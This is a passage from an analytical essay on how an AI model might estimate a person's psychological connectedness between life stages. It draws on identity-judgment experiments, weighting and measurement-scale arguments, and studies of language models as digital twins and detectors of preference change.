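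The researchers then estimated how much each symptom contributed separately. When moral change was one standard deviation greater, perceived identity change was 0.73 standard deviations greater. The figure was 0.15 for language problems. For memory loss it was −0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Memory may still deserve some weight. Among the 114 people who described Alzheimer's patients, the figure for memory loss was 0.28, about half the figure for moral change. This result was not statistically significant either, but it is too large to dismiss in such a small group. The respondents were also judging someone else, and Strohminger and Nichols had suggested earlier that a person who lost her memories might feel the loss more keenly than her friends did. But research cited in *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) found that people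 give morality special importance when judging themselves too, so the difference in perspective may only be one of degree.

### Weights for a particular person

All these experiments compare kinds of feature, but a memory that hardly matters to one person may explain most of another person's life. In *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept Determine Which Changes Disrupt Personal Identity*, Chen, Urminsky and Bartels (2016) proposed that people give the most importance to features with many causal links to other features.

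In the first experiment, 239 participants considered 16 features of themselves, of someone close to them or of people in general. These included childhood memories, honesty and shyness, along with a few deliberately unimportant features such as height. Participants marked which features caused which others and rated how much a change in each would disrupt the person's identity. Among those judging themselves, the average correlation between a feature's number of links and its rating was 0.34, but it fell to 0.15 for the 12 important features alone. The number of links helped to distinguish loyalty from height, but was much less useful for distinguishing loyalty from a cherished memory, which is the kind of comparison the assistant needs. In a second experiment, where participants listed their own important features, the correlation was 0.24.

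The third experiment tested whether causal links make a feature seem more important. Participants read about people such as Jack, whose memories of a lonely childhood had made him shy, awkward and fond of solitary activities. They then chose which of two people was more likely to be Jack, one without the memories or one without one of their effects, such as the shyness. In vignettes like this, where one feature caused three others, they chose the person who still had the cause 70 per cent of the time. When three features together caused a fourth, they chose the person who still had the shared effect 61 per cent of the time. A feature's causes therefore seemed to matter as well as its effects, whereas More's first test counts only a trait's effects on other traits.

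An assistant could use this idea to give the woman's memory of the camp its own weight. If the visit led to her conviction about famine relief, her plan to learn Arabic and a lifelong friendship, the memory has at least three links. But the count again depends on how finely her beliefs are divided. Splitting the conviction into five narrower beliefs would give the memory seven links instead of three. A second problem is that the experiments measured what people *believed* about causes, and the woman may mistakenly credit the camp with a conviction she already held before she went.

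### Improvement and decline

People's judgments also depend on whether they approve of a change. In *Moral Goodness Is the Essence of Personal Identity*, De Freitas, Cikara and colleagues (2018) compare two versions of a man named Bob. The first is generous at twenty and later becomes selfish and cruel, while the second starts out cruel and becomes generous. Both change by the same amount, but people are more willing to call the second Bob the same person. Tobia found the same difference in 2015, according to *One—But Not the Same*. De Freitas and colleagues attribute the difference to a common belief that everyone has a morally good true self, which emerges when people improve and disappears when they get worse.

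Improvement still matters to some extent. *Investigating the Moral Self* describes a 2016 finding by Prinz and Nichols that moral change in either direction disrupts perceived identity more than memory loss does. But a measure of connectedness should give the two Bobs the same score, since each has lost the same number of features. If the weights depended on the direction of change, the index would partly measure approval.

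Someone who thinks we should help whoever is in greatest need might see the woman's new preference for her grandchildren as a moral decline, while someone who thinks family comes first might say she has finally discovered what matters to her. They could agree about every fact and still disagree about how much she has changed, and an assistant that learned its weights from either of them would also learn that person's moral views.

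### Similarity or identity

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom object to this whole line of research in *Nothing Personal* (2018). They argue that many of the experiments fail to separate whether someone is *similar* to the person he used to be from whether he is *numerically* the same person, meaning one individual and not two. Identical twins may be very similar, but each needs a passport. If Bob becomes cruel, we may say that he is a different person, but we don't think that a new individual has come into existence.

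Language may contribute to the confusion. Lithuanian has one phrase for "the same" meaning one individual and another for "the same" meaning similar. Berniūnas and Dranseika used this distinction in an experiment that Everett and colleagues describe. When the researchers made the distinction explicit, participants were more willing to say that someone who had lost his memories was still the same person.

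De Freitas and colleagues reply that similarity can't explain why the two Bobs receive different ratings. They also think we should take people literally when they say that someone with brain damage is no longer there. Starmans and Bloom respond that decline does seem a bigger change than improvement, but deny that this has anything to do with survival. They compare the remarks about brain damage to "I'm just not myself today", which nobody means literally.

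Everett and colleagues tried to settle the matter by asking about duties. We owe special duties to our parents because of who they are, so if people think a change in someone's character reduces those duties, they may be thinking about identity. In the first study, 290 participants imagined that a scientist had swapped the brains of a loved one and a stranger. When both patients had lost their moral conscience, 40 per cent of participants said that neither was their loved one, compared with 32 per cent when both had lost their memories and 18 per cent when neither had changed psychologically. When told they could save only one patient, 23 per cent chose to save neither after the loss of conscience, compared with 5 per cent after the loss of memory.

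A second study asked 288 participants which patient they would care for at home. This time, the kind of loss made no reliable difference to whether they thought their loved one had survived. The first result could also arise because people feel less obliged to save someone who no longer cares about anybody, even when they have no doubt about who he is.

The objection is less damaging to the assistant than to the psychologists, because the assistant already knows that the woman is one individual and wants to know how strongly two stages of her life are connected. Similarity is closer to connectedness than numerical identity is, because similarity and connectedness both come in degrees. They still differ, since two strangers can be very similar without any of the causal links that Parfit required.

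### Whether these judgments are evidence about connectedness

At most, the experiments provide evidence about how much people think each connection matters. They cannot provide evidence about how many connections a person has kept, because the researchers told participants what had changed or asked them to report it. People's opinions would be useful if the right weights depend on what people care about, but they could be wrong if the weights are supposed to describe how a mind is organised.

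Even as evidence of what people care about, the judgments depend on their purpose. In *How Many of Us are There?*, Tierney, Howard and colleagues argue that people use more than one idea of personal identity. Participants read either that a person's core characteristics change a great deal in early adulthood or that they stay stable, then imagined that they had cheated on an exam. Those who read about change thought they deserved less punishment if the cheating was a year ago, but not if it was a week ago. In another experiment, the same passages had no significant effect on how anxious people felt about a future root canal.

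People seem to use psychological connections when they think about blame but largely ignore them when they think about pain. None of these experiments tested how far people think an old instruction should bind someone who has changed. An assistant that took its weights from the brain-transplant study would assume that people judge instructions the same way they judge whether Jim is still the same person.

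The weights may also depend on who takes part. *Investigating the Moral Self* describes a project in which people who scored higher on a measure of psychopathy gave moral features less extra weight, or none. An average across participants does not describe any particular person, and there is no obvious reason for it to override the woman's own view.

### The woman's own weights

Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, set out in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), gives a person's view of herself a larger role. According to this theory, a later person is the same as an earlier one if the later person's features grow causally out of the earlier one's, the two are close enough, and no rival is as close. Closeness has several dimensions that must be weighted, and Nozick allowed a person's conception of herself to help set the weights. If a scholar and an athlete suffered the same memory loss,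 the scholar might survive less fully because she had built her idea of herself around what she knew.

In an ordinary life there are no rival continuers, so only the weights and the requirement of being close enough matter. The assistant could ask the woman what she would have to lose before she felt like someone else, but her answer may change too. Suppose that at forty-one she would have given values and traits a weight of 0.6, and memories and intentions 0.2 each, while at sixty-one she would give memories 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. If she has become A, her index is 0.41 by her earlier weights and 0.59 by her later ones. If she has become B, it is 0.63 by the earlier weights and 0.41 by the later ones.

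Averaging the two sets of weights wouldn't be neutral, because the assistant would have to decide how much each stage should count, which is what it needed the index for. It could instead use the weights she chose at forty-one. Those would at least have been fixed before she knew what she was going to lose, and it would be harder for her to choose weights to her advantage later. But her earlier self would then be deciding how much authority it has.

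### An index or an underlying cause

If connectedness were a single thing that the component scores measured imperfectly, the assistant might be able to discover the right weights instead of choosing them. Several thermometers in one room agree because they respond to the same air temperature, and a scientist can learn from their readings which one is most reliable. A consumer price index, by contrast, is defined by its formula. It weights the prices of bread, rent and fuel by what households spend on them, and no single underlying price makes them all rise and fall.

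Parfit's definition makes connectedness more like the price index. Connectedness *consists* of memories, intentions and other connections, and doesn't cause them. Correlations among the components could still show whether they have a common cause. Suppose researchers measured the three component scores for thousands of people over twenty years and found these correlations:

| Pair of components | Correlation |
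|---|---|
| Memories and intentions | 0.42 |
| Memories and values | 0.35 |
| Intentions and values | 0.30 |

A single cause would produce this pattern if its own correlations with memories, intentions and values were 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, because the correlation for each pair would then be the product of two of these numbers. For example, 0.7 × 0.6 is 0.42. But this is weak evidence, since three positive correlations can usually be explained in this way. A proper test needs at least four components. If the researchers added abilities as a fourth, a single cause would require

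$$r_{12}\,r_{34} = r_{13}\,r_{24} = r_{14}\,r_{23}$$

where *r*₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second components, and so on. Real data could easily violate this.

Passing the test still wouldn't show that the common cause was connectedness. Good health might preserve memories, plans and values together, and a talkative person might score well on everything because she gives the assistant more evidence. The components may also sustain one another. For example, someone who still cares about famine may keep thinking about the camp.

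There is already some evidence that brain damage and disease can impair one component more than another. Tierney and colleagues describe patients with brain damage who can't recall a single episode from their past but still know what their personality is like. Frontotemporal dementia and Alzheimer's disease also damage moral behaviour and memory to different degrees. A single cause might explain much of the variation in the components among healthy people, but it couldn't explain these cases.

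The correlations also wouldn't measure how much each component matters. In the invented example, memories have the strongest link with the common cause, at 0.7. That makes them the best single guide to how much else a person has kept, but they may not be the component that matters most.

High correlations between the components would make the choice of weights less important, though. If a woman scored 0.58 for memories, 0.60 for intentions and 0.62 for values, any weighted average would fall between 0.58 and 0.62. The weights matter for A and B because their component scores are uneven.

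### What halving the index would mean

Suppose the index falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the assistant therefore halves the weight it gives to the earlier stage's wishes. This makes sense only if 0.4 represents half as much connectedness as 0.8, which depends on the type of scale.

On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers means anything. The runner who finished fourth in a race took longer than the runner who finished second, but not necessarily twice as long. On a ratio scale, such as length, zero means there is none of the quantity, and four metres is twice as long as two. We can replace the numbers on an ordinal scale with any others in the same order, but the only change we can make to a ratio scale is to multiply every number by the same positive constant, as when we convert metres to feet.

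If the index is only ordinal, the assistant could square every score without losing any information. Scores of 0.8 and 0.4 would become 0.64 and 0.16, and the same change in the woman would reduce the weight of her earlier wishes by three-quarters instead of half. Squaring can also reverse a decision. B's index of 0.63 kept the donations going, but squaring it gives 0.40, which would stop them, even though B would still rank above A.

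A count of memories is a ratio scale for the number of memories on a list, since 20 is twice as many as 10 and a person can have none. It is a ratio scale for connectedness only if every memory adds the same amount, however many others the person has kept. But the only memory that survives from a lost decade may well matter more than the thirtieth memory of a well-remembered one. Ratings from experiments don't solve the problem. The differences of 1.4 and 2.5 points can serve as weights only if each step on the seven-point scale is the same size, and nothing in the study guarantees that.

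Even a perfect ratio scale wouldn't show that concern should be proportional to connectedness. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* argues that someone may reasonably care about a later stage of herself more than in proportion to the connections between them, because she values her life as a whole or because the later stage is closer to the person she wants to be. Nozick's theory avoids much of this difficulty because it requires only a ranking by closeness and a minimum degree of closeness. An assistant that multiplies utilities by the index needs both a ratio scale and a reason to make concern proportional to connectedness.

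### Comparisons that don't depend on the weights

Some comparisons hold whatever the weights are. Suppose there is a third possible later stage, C, who has kept 0.80 of the woman's memories, 0.50 of her intentions and 0.40 of her values and traits. A's component scores are 0.75, 0.40 and 0.30, so C is ahead on every one. The difference between their indexes is

$$C - A = 0.05\,w_m + 0.10\,w_i + 0.10\,w_v$$

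where the weights are for memories, intentions, and values and traits. This is positive for any positive weights. More generally, if one stage scores at least as high as another on every component and higher on at least one, it ranks first under any positive weights. Economists call this dominance. It needs only ordinal information, because squaring or otherwise stretching the scores on one component doesn't change who is ahead on it.

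Neither A nor B dominates the other. Subtracting B's component scores from A's gives

$$A - B = (0.75 - 0.25)\,w_m + (0.40 - 0.50)\,w_i + (0.30 - 0.80)\,w_v$$

A ranks higher only if this is greater than zero, so that

$$0.50\,w_m > 0.50\,w_v + 0.10\,w_i$$

Dividing by 0.50 gives the condition stated earlier, that the weight for memories must exceed the weight for values and traits plus one-fifth of the weight for intentions. Whenever each stage scores higher than the other on at least one component, the choice of weights determines which stage is favoured.

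The assistant doesn't always need exact weights to settle such a case. If values and traits count at least as much as memories, and intentions count for something, B must rank above A. More's ranking supports this, and so do the experiments on morality if we treat their results as weights for whole components. Because these sources have different weaknesses, their agreement is more useful than a precise figure from any one of them.

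B and C are harder to rank. They have kept the same share of intentions, so B ranks higher only if 0.40 times the weight for values and traits exceeds 0.55 times the weight for memories, which means values and traits must count more than 1.375 times as much as memories. More's order can't settle this, because he doesn't estimate how much more values matter than memories. The transplant study suggests a ratio of about 1.8, which would rank B higher, but only if the study's seven-point scale measures ratios.

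### One number, three numbers or a range

The assistant could report all three component scores, a single index, or the range of indexes that reasonable weights would produce. To keep that range fairly narrow, it could require each component to have a weight of at least 0.1, and the values-and-traits component to have at least as much weight as either of the others.

| Stage | Memories | Intentions | Values and traits | Range with any positive weights | Range with the restricted weights |
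|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.51 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.80 | 0.52 to 0.72 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.45 to 0.59 |

A single number is easy to use in a decision rule, but it hides the choice of weights. A range shows how much the result depends on that choice, though two stages' ranges can overlap even when one stage ranks higher under every set of weights. The ranges for A and C overlap in both columns, but the same weights must apply to both stages, and C then always ranks above A. Only the component scores show this. The assistant should therefore keep the three scores and its limits on the weights, and calculate a range when it has a decision to make.

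These ranges also assume that the component scores are exact. C leads A by only 0.10 (one item in ten) on intentions and by the same margin on values and traits, so two mistakes could undo its dominance. The assistant would have to widen the ranges to allow for such errors.

The threshold for the famine-relief instruction is 0.6. If the woman has become A or C, her whole range under the restricted weights falls below it, and the donations stop. C's range reaches 0.59, however, so a small measurement error could change that result. If she has become B, the range runs from 0.52 to 0.72. The assistant could then continue or stop the donations by choosing different reasonable weights, so the index alone does not determine what it should do.

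## What a language model can infer from a person's records

The comparison of A, B and C took the component scores as given. To produce real scores, the assistant would need a language model to read the woman's messages, diaries and bank statements from both periods and infer what she remembered, intended and valued in each, because few of those records would state this directly.

### An estimate in five steps

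The model first selects dated records from two periods of a person's life, such as the years when she was forty-one and sixty-one. It reads each period's records separately and lists her memories, intentions, values and traits at that age. It then looks for each earlier feature in the later list, estimates the probability that she kept it, and combines the probabilities into a score for each kind of feature.

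Selecting records can go wrong because the kinds of records a person keeps can change even when the person hasn't. At forty-one the woman may have written long diary entries about world poverty, and at sixty-one short messages about who is collecting the children from school. An assistant that compared the two might conclude that her concerns had narrowed, when she had only stopped keeping a diary. It should compare similar kinds of records where it can, but some kinds will exist for only one period.

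When the model lists her features, the main danger is that it can give a plausible answer with hardly any evidence. If no record from the earlier year mentions religion, the model can still guess how religious a forty-one-year-old charity donor would be, and the guess will look just like an inference from her letters. The assistant should therefore make the model cite a record for every feature it fills in and leave the others blank. It should also hide the later records while the model reads the earlier ones, so that the model doesn't attribute her present opinions to her earlier self.

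A model can't reliably match a person's beliefs across time by wording alone. A woman who writes "I still believe in giving" could mean famine relief at forty-one and her grandchildren's school fees at sixty-one. Even a correct match shows only that the beliefs are similar, so the assistant also needs evidence about causes, such as its log of reminders.

Missing records cause trouble when the assistant combines the results. Suppose she held ten values at forty-one, but her later records bear on only six of them. The model gives four of the six a 0.9 chance of having survived and the other two a 0.2 chance, so the expected number of survivors among the six is 4. The component score then depends on what the assistant does about the other four:

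| Treatment of the four values with no later record | Calculation | Component score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 4/6 | 0.67 |
| Count them as lost | 4/10 | 0.40 |
| Count them as kept | 8/10 | 0.80 |
| Assume she is like the average person, who keeps 90 per cent of such values | 7.6/10 | 0.76 |

If the model's six judgments are independent, their uncertainty adds a typical error of only about 0.08 to the ten-value score:

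$$\frac{\sqrt{4(0.9)(0.1) + 2(0.2)(0.8)}}{10} \approx 0.08$$

The missing records leave a range of 0.40, which is five times as large. If values and traits have a weight of 0.6, the missing records could move the index by 0.24. Filling the gaps with what the average person does gives a single figure that doesn't show this range, and nearly half of the 7.6 values in that calculation come from what other people do.

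### Whether any system estimates connectedness

No published system seems to carry out these steps for a real person. The nearest attempt is in *Eigenism*, which uses three models. One produces estimates for a person, a spouse and a best friend by weighing evidence such as conversations and shared projects. Another divides a typical lifetime's attention among the people present, and the third divides identity into layers, such as private memories and cultural background. All three describe a representative person, and none takes two sets of dated records as input.

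*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the continuity of an AI agent. It averages 1 minus the distance between each state of the agent and the one before. A program can inspect an agent's stored instructions and memories directly, but it can't inspect a person's mind that way. The formula is also unsuitable for estimating connectedness over many steps, because it compares only successive states. An agent that changed by 2 per cent at every step would score 0.98 even if it ended up with little or nothing in common with its original state.

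The available evidence therefore covers parts of the task: detecting changes in someone's preferences, predicting her answers to questions, and inferring her personality from her writing.

### How often people's preferences change

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models detect changes in a user's preferences. To simulate users whose preferences changed at a realistic rate, the researchers first followed 160 real people for 13 weeks.

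The participants completed seven surveys, about two weeks apart. Each time, they used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences about things such as food, crowds, risk and making sacrifices to help others. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, chose six preferences it might affect, and rated those six before and afterwards. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

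The researchers had complete ratings for 470 events that had happened or were under way. After 17.5 per cent of these events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. This share depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 45.7 per cent at two points and falling to 6.6 per cent at four.

Some of this movement must be noise, because people don't give exactly the same rating twice even when nothing has happened. The calculation excluded events that participants had cancelled or delayed, so it offers no comparison with uneventful fortnights. Random variation could produce the whole 17.5 per cent if each rating had a chance *q* of about 0.13 of moving three points or more:

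$$1 - (1-q)^6 - 6q(1-q)^5 - q^6 \approx 0.175$$

Independent noise of this kind would move about 2.2 ratings on average in the events that counted. The actual average was 2.61, so the ratings tended to move together. The events may have changed related preferences, but a participant who rushed through one survey would also shift several ratings at once. The 17.5 per cent therefore measures how often large moves came after an event, and the share that the event caused is probably smaller. Other researchers could estimate that smaller share from the ratings attached to cancelled events.

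The study is also a limited guide to a woman of sixty-one, because nearly all the participants were between 18 and 39, and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training. It covered thirteen weeks, which is long enough for someone to stop liking spicy food but perhaps too short for them to lose a conviction about famine.

### Whether models notice a change

For their benchmark, Li and colleagues generated six months of conversation for each of 360 simulated users, averaging about 4,300 turns per user. Each life event had a 15 per cent chance of changing two to five related preferences. The user mentioned the event without stating the new preferences, but sometimes expressed them in later conversations.

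In one example, a user who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks. She later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. The model being tested has to choose the reply that suits her now from five options, one of which suits her old preference. The researchers know the right answer because the program set her preferences, but they could not know it with a real user's conversations.

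They put 4,245 such questions to 25 models: eight from OpenAI (including o3 and GPT-5), nine Gemini models up to 3.1 Pro, and eight Claude models up to Opus 4.5. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 52.8 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41.2 per cent, and GPT-5 scored 13.5 per cent, below the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

Models can score below chance because the researchers kept only questions that all five models in a screening group had answered wrongly without the full history. Four of those five were also among the 25. The screening removed most questions where the correct reply also looked the most natural, so a model that followed its general impression would do worse than one that guessed. When the researchers instead kept every question that at least three of the five had missed, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.7 per cent. The percentages therefore don't show how often a model would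 misread an ordinary user.

When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29.2 per cent of the time on average, and all 25 chose it more often than the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly. All 25 were also less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. Both effects are fairly small, and the models made most of the same mistakes whether or not a preference had changed.

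If a model misses a change, it overestimates the woman's connectedness to her earlier self, and if it misreads a preference she has kept, it underestimates it. Claude Opus 4.5 was right about 54.8 per cent of unchanged preferences, and it chose the old value for roughly 15 per cent of changed ones. If it judged ten of the woman's preferences at these rates, a true score of 0.80 would come out at about 0.47 on average, and a true score of 0.30 at about 0.27. A difference of 0.50 between two women would therefore shrink to about 0.20.

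### Newer models and the missing inference

Li and colleagues also gave 200 questions about changed preferences to two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations, with one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

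The models often failed to work out what the life event implied. Adding a single sentence that stated the new preference raised their scores by 22 and 11 percentage points. Cutting the history from a median of 117,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to 5,300 didn't help, so the problem wasn't simply the amount of text.

The researchers reported no scores for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or for any Claude model newer than Opus 4.5, such as Claude Fable 5.2, and none seem to have appeared since. Gemini 4 Argon's 63.5 per cent suggests that newer models can do much better than the original 25, though GPT-6 Astra's result shows that they don't always.

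People can usually make the inference in these cases. Three annotators saw the old preference and the conversation about the event, and a majority of them chose the intended new preference for 52 of 60 questions. But a language model had decided how each event would change the user's preferences. A real chief executive might still enjoy Socratic discussion, and an assistant that assumed otherwise would be wrong.

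*Do AI Personas Grow?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust such assumptions. In the study, language models played 100 invented people and answered a personality questionnaire as each of them before and after events such as marriage, retirement and unemployment. The models' answers shifted about as often on traits that these events usually leave unchanged in real people as on traits that they usually change. The shifts were usually too small, and the invented people differed from one another only a quarter to a third as much as real people do. The assistant can treat the woman's retirement as a reason to look for changes, but not as evidence that her values changed in the usual way.

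The benchmark also shows that a keyword search can miss important records, which matters because an assistant with twenty years of data might search for relevant passages instead of reading everything. Li and colleagues tried a standard keyword search, and it found the conversation about the crucial life event for only 18.5 per cent of questions, compared with 22.1 per cent for a random selection of the same size. That conversation may not contain the search terms, since someone discussing a promotion doesn't mention Socratic discussion. A search for "famine" would likewise miss the message in which the woman announces her first grandchild, even if that was when her priorities changed.

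Summaries did no better. GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 21.5 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon's to 42.0 per cent when they answered from their own notes on the relevant conversations, even though they had been told to record any preference that had changed. The assistant should therefore keep the original records and read whole periods at a time, because a summary written when the person is fifty may leave out something that matters when they are sixty-one.

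### Digital twins

A digital twin is a language model given data about one person and asked to answer as that person would. The assistant could build one twin from the woman's records at forty-one and another from those at sixty-one, ask both the same questions, and compare their answers. This would work only if each twin captured what was distinctive about her at that age.

Much of the research uses *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers to more than 500 questions from 2,058 people, collected in four waves. Researchers give a model some of a person's answers and ask it to predict other answers. They usually measure accuracy as 1 minus the error as a fraction of the scale's range. In an example from *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a model that answers 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale is 0.833 accurate.

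Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, tested six models on 17 tasks from this dataset and found accuracies between 67.8 and 72.0 per cent. A model can score highly on this measure without knowing anything about the individual, because predictions get partial credit for being close. If five people answer 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale, a model that predicts 4 for all of them is 80 per cent accurate.

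Correlations across people, which show whether a model can tell one person from another, were mostly below 0.30. For about half the tasks, they were no higher than chance could explain. Correlations within each person's set of answers were much higher, but most people's answers follow a similar pattern, so this is the normativeness problem again.

Models predicted better with relevant information, and in a further study of personality questionnaires they did almost as well with only the answers most closely related to personality as with everything available. Supplying the date or a description of current events made little difference. When Zhang and Ma used surveys from different stages of the COVID-19 pandemic, DeepSeek V4-Flash's accuracy stayed between 0.765 and 0.770 whatever date or context they supplied. The assistant therefore can't recreate the woman at forty-one by giving her current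 twin a date twenty years earlier, so any difference between the twins has to come from the records.

### Why a person's own consistency is the ceiling

Nobody should expect a twin to be 100 per cent accurate, because people don't always answer the same question the same way. When participants in *Twin-2K-500* answered the same questions again, their new answers predicted their earlier ones with 81.72 per cent accuracy. The best twins were about 72 per cent accurate, or about 88 per cent of the participants' own figure.

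Suppose the woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten. Her answers on two different days will then agree 82 per cent of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A twin that perfectly copied her answer from one day would also match her answer on another day 82 per cent of the time, and the mismatches would come from her own variation. A twin that always gave her usual answer would match 90 per cent of the time, so her own consistency isn't a strict mathematical limit. It is still the right standard for a twin built from records, because the records contain the same day-to-day variation.

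The interval between the two answers has to be short, because some differences between surveys are genuine changes of opinion, as Bang, Kim and Min (2026) point out in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*. There should be few such changes over two weeks, but changes over twenty years are what the assistant is meant to measure.

A twin can also be too consistent. The updated version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024) reports simulating 200 people twice with Claude Opus 5.5. Simulations based on interviews gave the same answer both times to 92 per cent of the items on a personality questionnaire, while the people themselves did so for only 58 per cent after two weeks. A twin this consistent may only be repeating the same guess. If that guess comes from what the records of both periods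 have in common, or from what people are generally like, the woman will seem not to have changed.

### Inferring personality from writing

Most of these twins had people's answers to other questions, whereas the assistant would mainly have things the woman wrote for other reasons. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task of working from such writing in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*. They gave models the Facebook posts of 125 people, typically under 1,000 words per person, and asked them to complete a 60-item personality questionnaire as each author would.

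The researchers compared the results with two baselines that used nothing the person had written. One drew scores at random from the range found in the general population, and the other asked the same model to fill in the questionnaire without seeing any posts. GPT-4's estimates of openness from the posts were off by an average of 0.50 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.68 for the random scores. But Gemma, a much smaller model, was off by only 0.47 points without reading any posts. Across all the traits and models, reading the posts reduced the error in some cases but not in others, and longer samples of writing didn't consistently reduce it.

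Di Cursi and colleagues tested only GPT-4 and three small models, all now old. Current models would probably do better, and the woman's assistant has far more than 1,000 words to work from. The no-text baseline would still be just as useful, because if a model describes the woman in much the same way with and without her diaries, the description isn't evidence about her.

### How a pull towards the average makes two stages look alike

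The average errors hide the models' tendency to give answers too close to the typical one, which matters a great deal for measuring change. GPT-4's error on openness was about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of people and about 1.1 for the least open quarter. Its answers stayed too close to what is typical of Facebook users, who tend to be fairly open. Zhang and Ma found a similar tendency in every task they examined. The higher a person's real answer, the more the twin's answer fell short of it. Some of this would happen even with a perfect twin, because an unusually high answer is partly due to chance, but their twins' answers also varied too little.

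A simple model of this pull is

$$\text{inferred rating} = m + k(t - m)$$

where *t* is the woman's true rating, *m* is the population average, and *k* is the share of her difference from the average that the model detects. Suppose *k* is 0.4 at both ages:

| Value | True, at 41 | True, at 61 | Average | Inferred, at 41 | Inferred, at 61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping strangers | 7 | 3 | 5 | 5.8 | 4.2 |
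| Family | 4 | 7 | 6 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Adventure | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Fairness | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Status | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

If the assistant counts a value as lost when its rating moves by two points or more, she has lost three of the five by her true ratings and should score 0.40. None of the inferred ratings moves that far, so the assistant gives her a score of 1. The correlation between her two profiles is also higher with the inferred ratings (0.75) than with the true ones (0.17).

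The distinctive correlation, which subtracts the population averages first, avoids this error. It is the same for the true and inferred ratings, because multiplying all her differences from the average by 0.4 doesn't change how they correlate. The assistant could also recover the true ratings by dividing each difference by *k*, but it would have to know *k*, and the division would make any random error in the inferred ratings 2.5 times as large.

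The pull toward the average can also make a person seem to have changed when she hasn't. Suppose the woman rates fairness at 7 at both ages and the average is 4. If she left few records at forty-one, *k* might be 0.2 for that year and 0.9 for the later one. The inferred ratings would be 4.6 and 6.7, and the assistant would report that she had come to care much more about fairness. It can test for this by cutting the later records down to the same amount and kind as the earlier ones and repeating the estimate.

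Simulations of change over time show a similar compression. *Benchmarking Psychological Dynamics in Generative Agents* (2026) found that models correctly predicted the direction of well-established psychological relations 84.3 per cent of the time, but understated how much a person's psychological states vary over time. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models playing a character kept giving the same questionnaire answers throughout a conversation, while their observable behaviour drifted towards the average. An assistant that relied on a twin's questionnaire answers could miss this kind of drift.

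### Checking an estimator without a true value

Nobody knows the woman's real connectedness, so nobody can check an estimate of it directly. But we can test the estimator on two cases where we know roughly what the answer should be. If the assistant splits her records from one year into two random halves and treats them as separate stages, the estimate should show that she has kept almost everything. If the assistant compares her records at forty-one with a stranger's at sixty-one, the estimate should show almost no distinctive connections.

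Suppose an estimator gives 0.70 for the two halves of one year, 0.55 for strangers, and 0.65 for the woman over twenty years. Her score is then two-thirds of the way from a stranger's to that of someone who hasn't changed:

$$\frac{0.65 - 0.55}{0.70 - 0.55} \approx 0.67$$

The usable part of the scale is only 0.15 wide, so an error of 0.05 in her score would move this figure by a third.

Researchers could test the range in between with simulated lives. They would decide which memories, plans and values each invented person keeps over twenty years, generate records to match, and check whether the estimator recovers the right component scores. Some of these people should experience major events without changing, to show whether the estimator reports change just because an event occurred. Wang and colleagues included a similar check by repeating the questionnaire with no event in between. But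 an estimator that works on invented people may still fail on real ones, especially if the invented people are too much alike.

For a real person, the assistant can hold back some later records and try to predict them. It might use the woman's records at forty-one to predict how she responded to particular charity appeals at sixty-one, then compare its predictions with those for an average woman of her age. If the earlier records help predict her unusual choices, something distinctive about her has probably lasted. If they don't, she may have changed, or the model may be bad at prediction. Testing the same model on people whose lives are well documented would help separate these explanations. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) uses a long-running American survey to test forecasts of how people's lives turn out, and a similar survey could be used for this test.

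Informants can provide evidence from outside the woman's own records. A sister who knew her at both ages could say whether she used to talk about famine and whether she still does. The assistant should ask about specific features rather than whether she is still the same person, since answers to that question depend partly on whether people approve of the change. It should also look mainly at ways the woman is unusual, because a sister and a model could both correctly say that she loves her family without knowing much about her.

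The estimator's probabilities should be calibrated, so that when it gives features an 80 per cent chance of having survived, about 80 per cent of them have. Confidence can also be used to select which questions a twin answers. Chan, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing*, built twins of 88 survey workers with GPT-4o, an older model, and used a twin's answer only when its confidence was above 75 per cent. The average error on a seven-point scale was 0.97 for those questions and 1.22 for all questions, which implies about 1.48 for the questions left to the person. The confidence ratings were therefore somewhat useful, but an error of nearly one point is still large for measuring change.

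Calibration is not enough by itself. If 60 per cent of people keep a certain conviction for twenty years, an estimator that gives everyone a 0.6 chance is perfectly calibrated and knows nothing about any of them. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for kept, 0 for lost), shows the difference:

$$0.6(1 - 0.6)^2 + 0.4(0 - 0.6)^2 = 0.24$$

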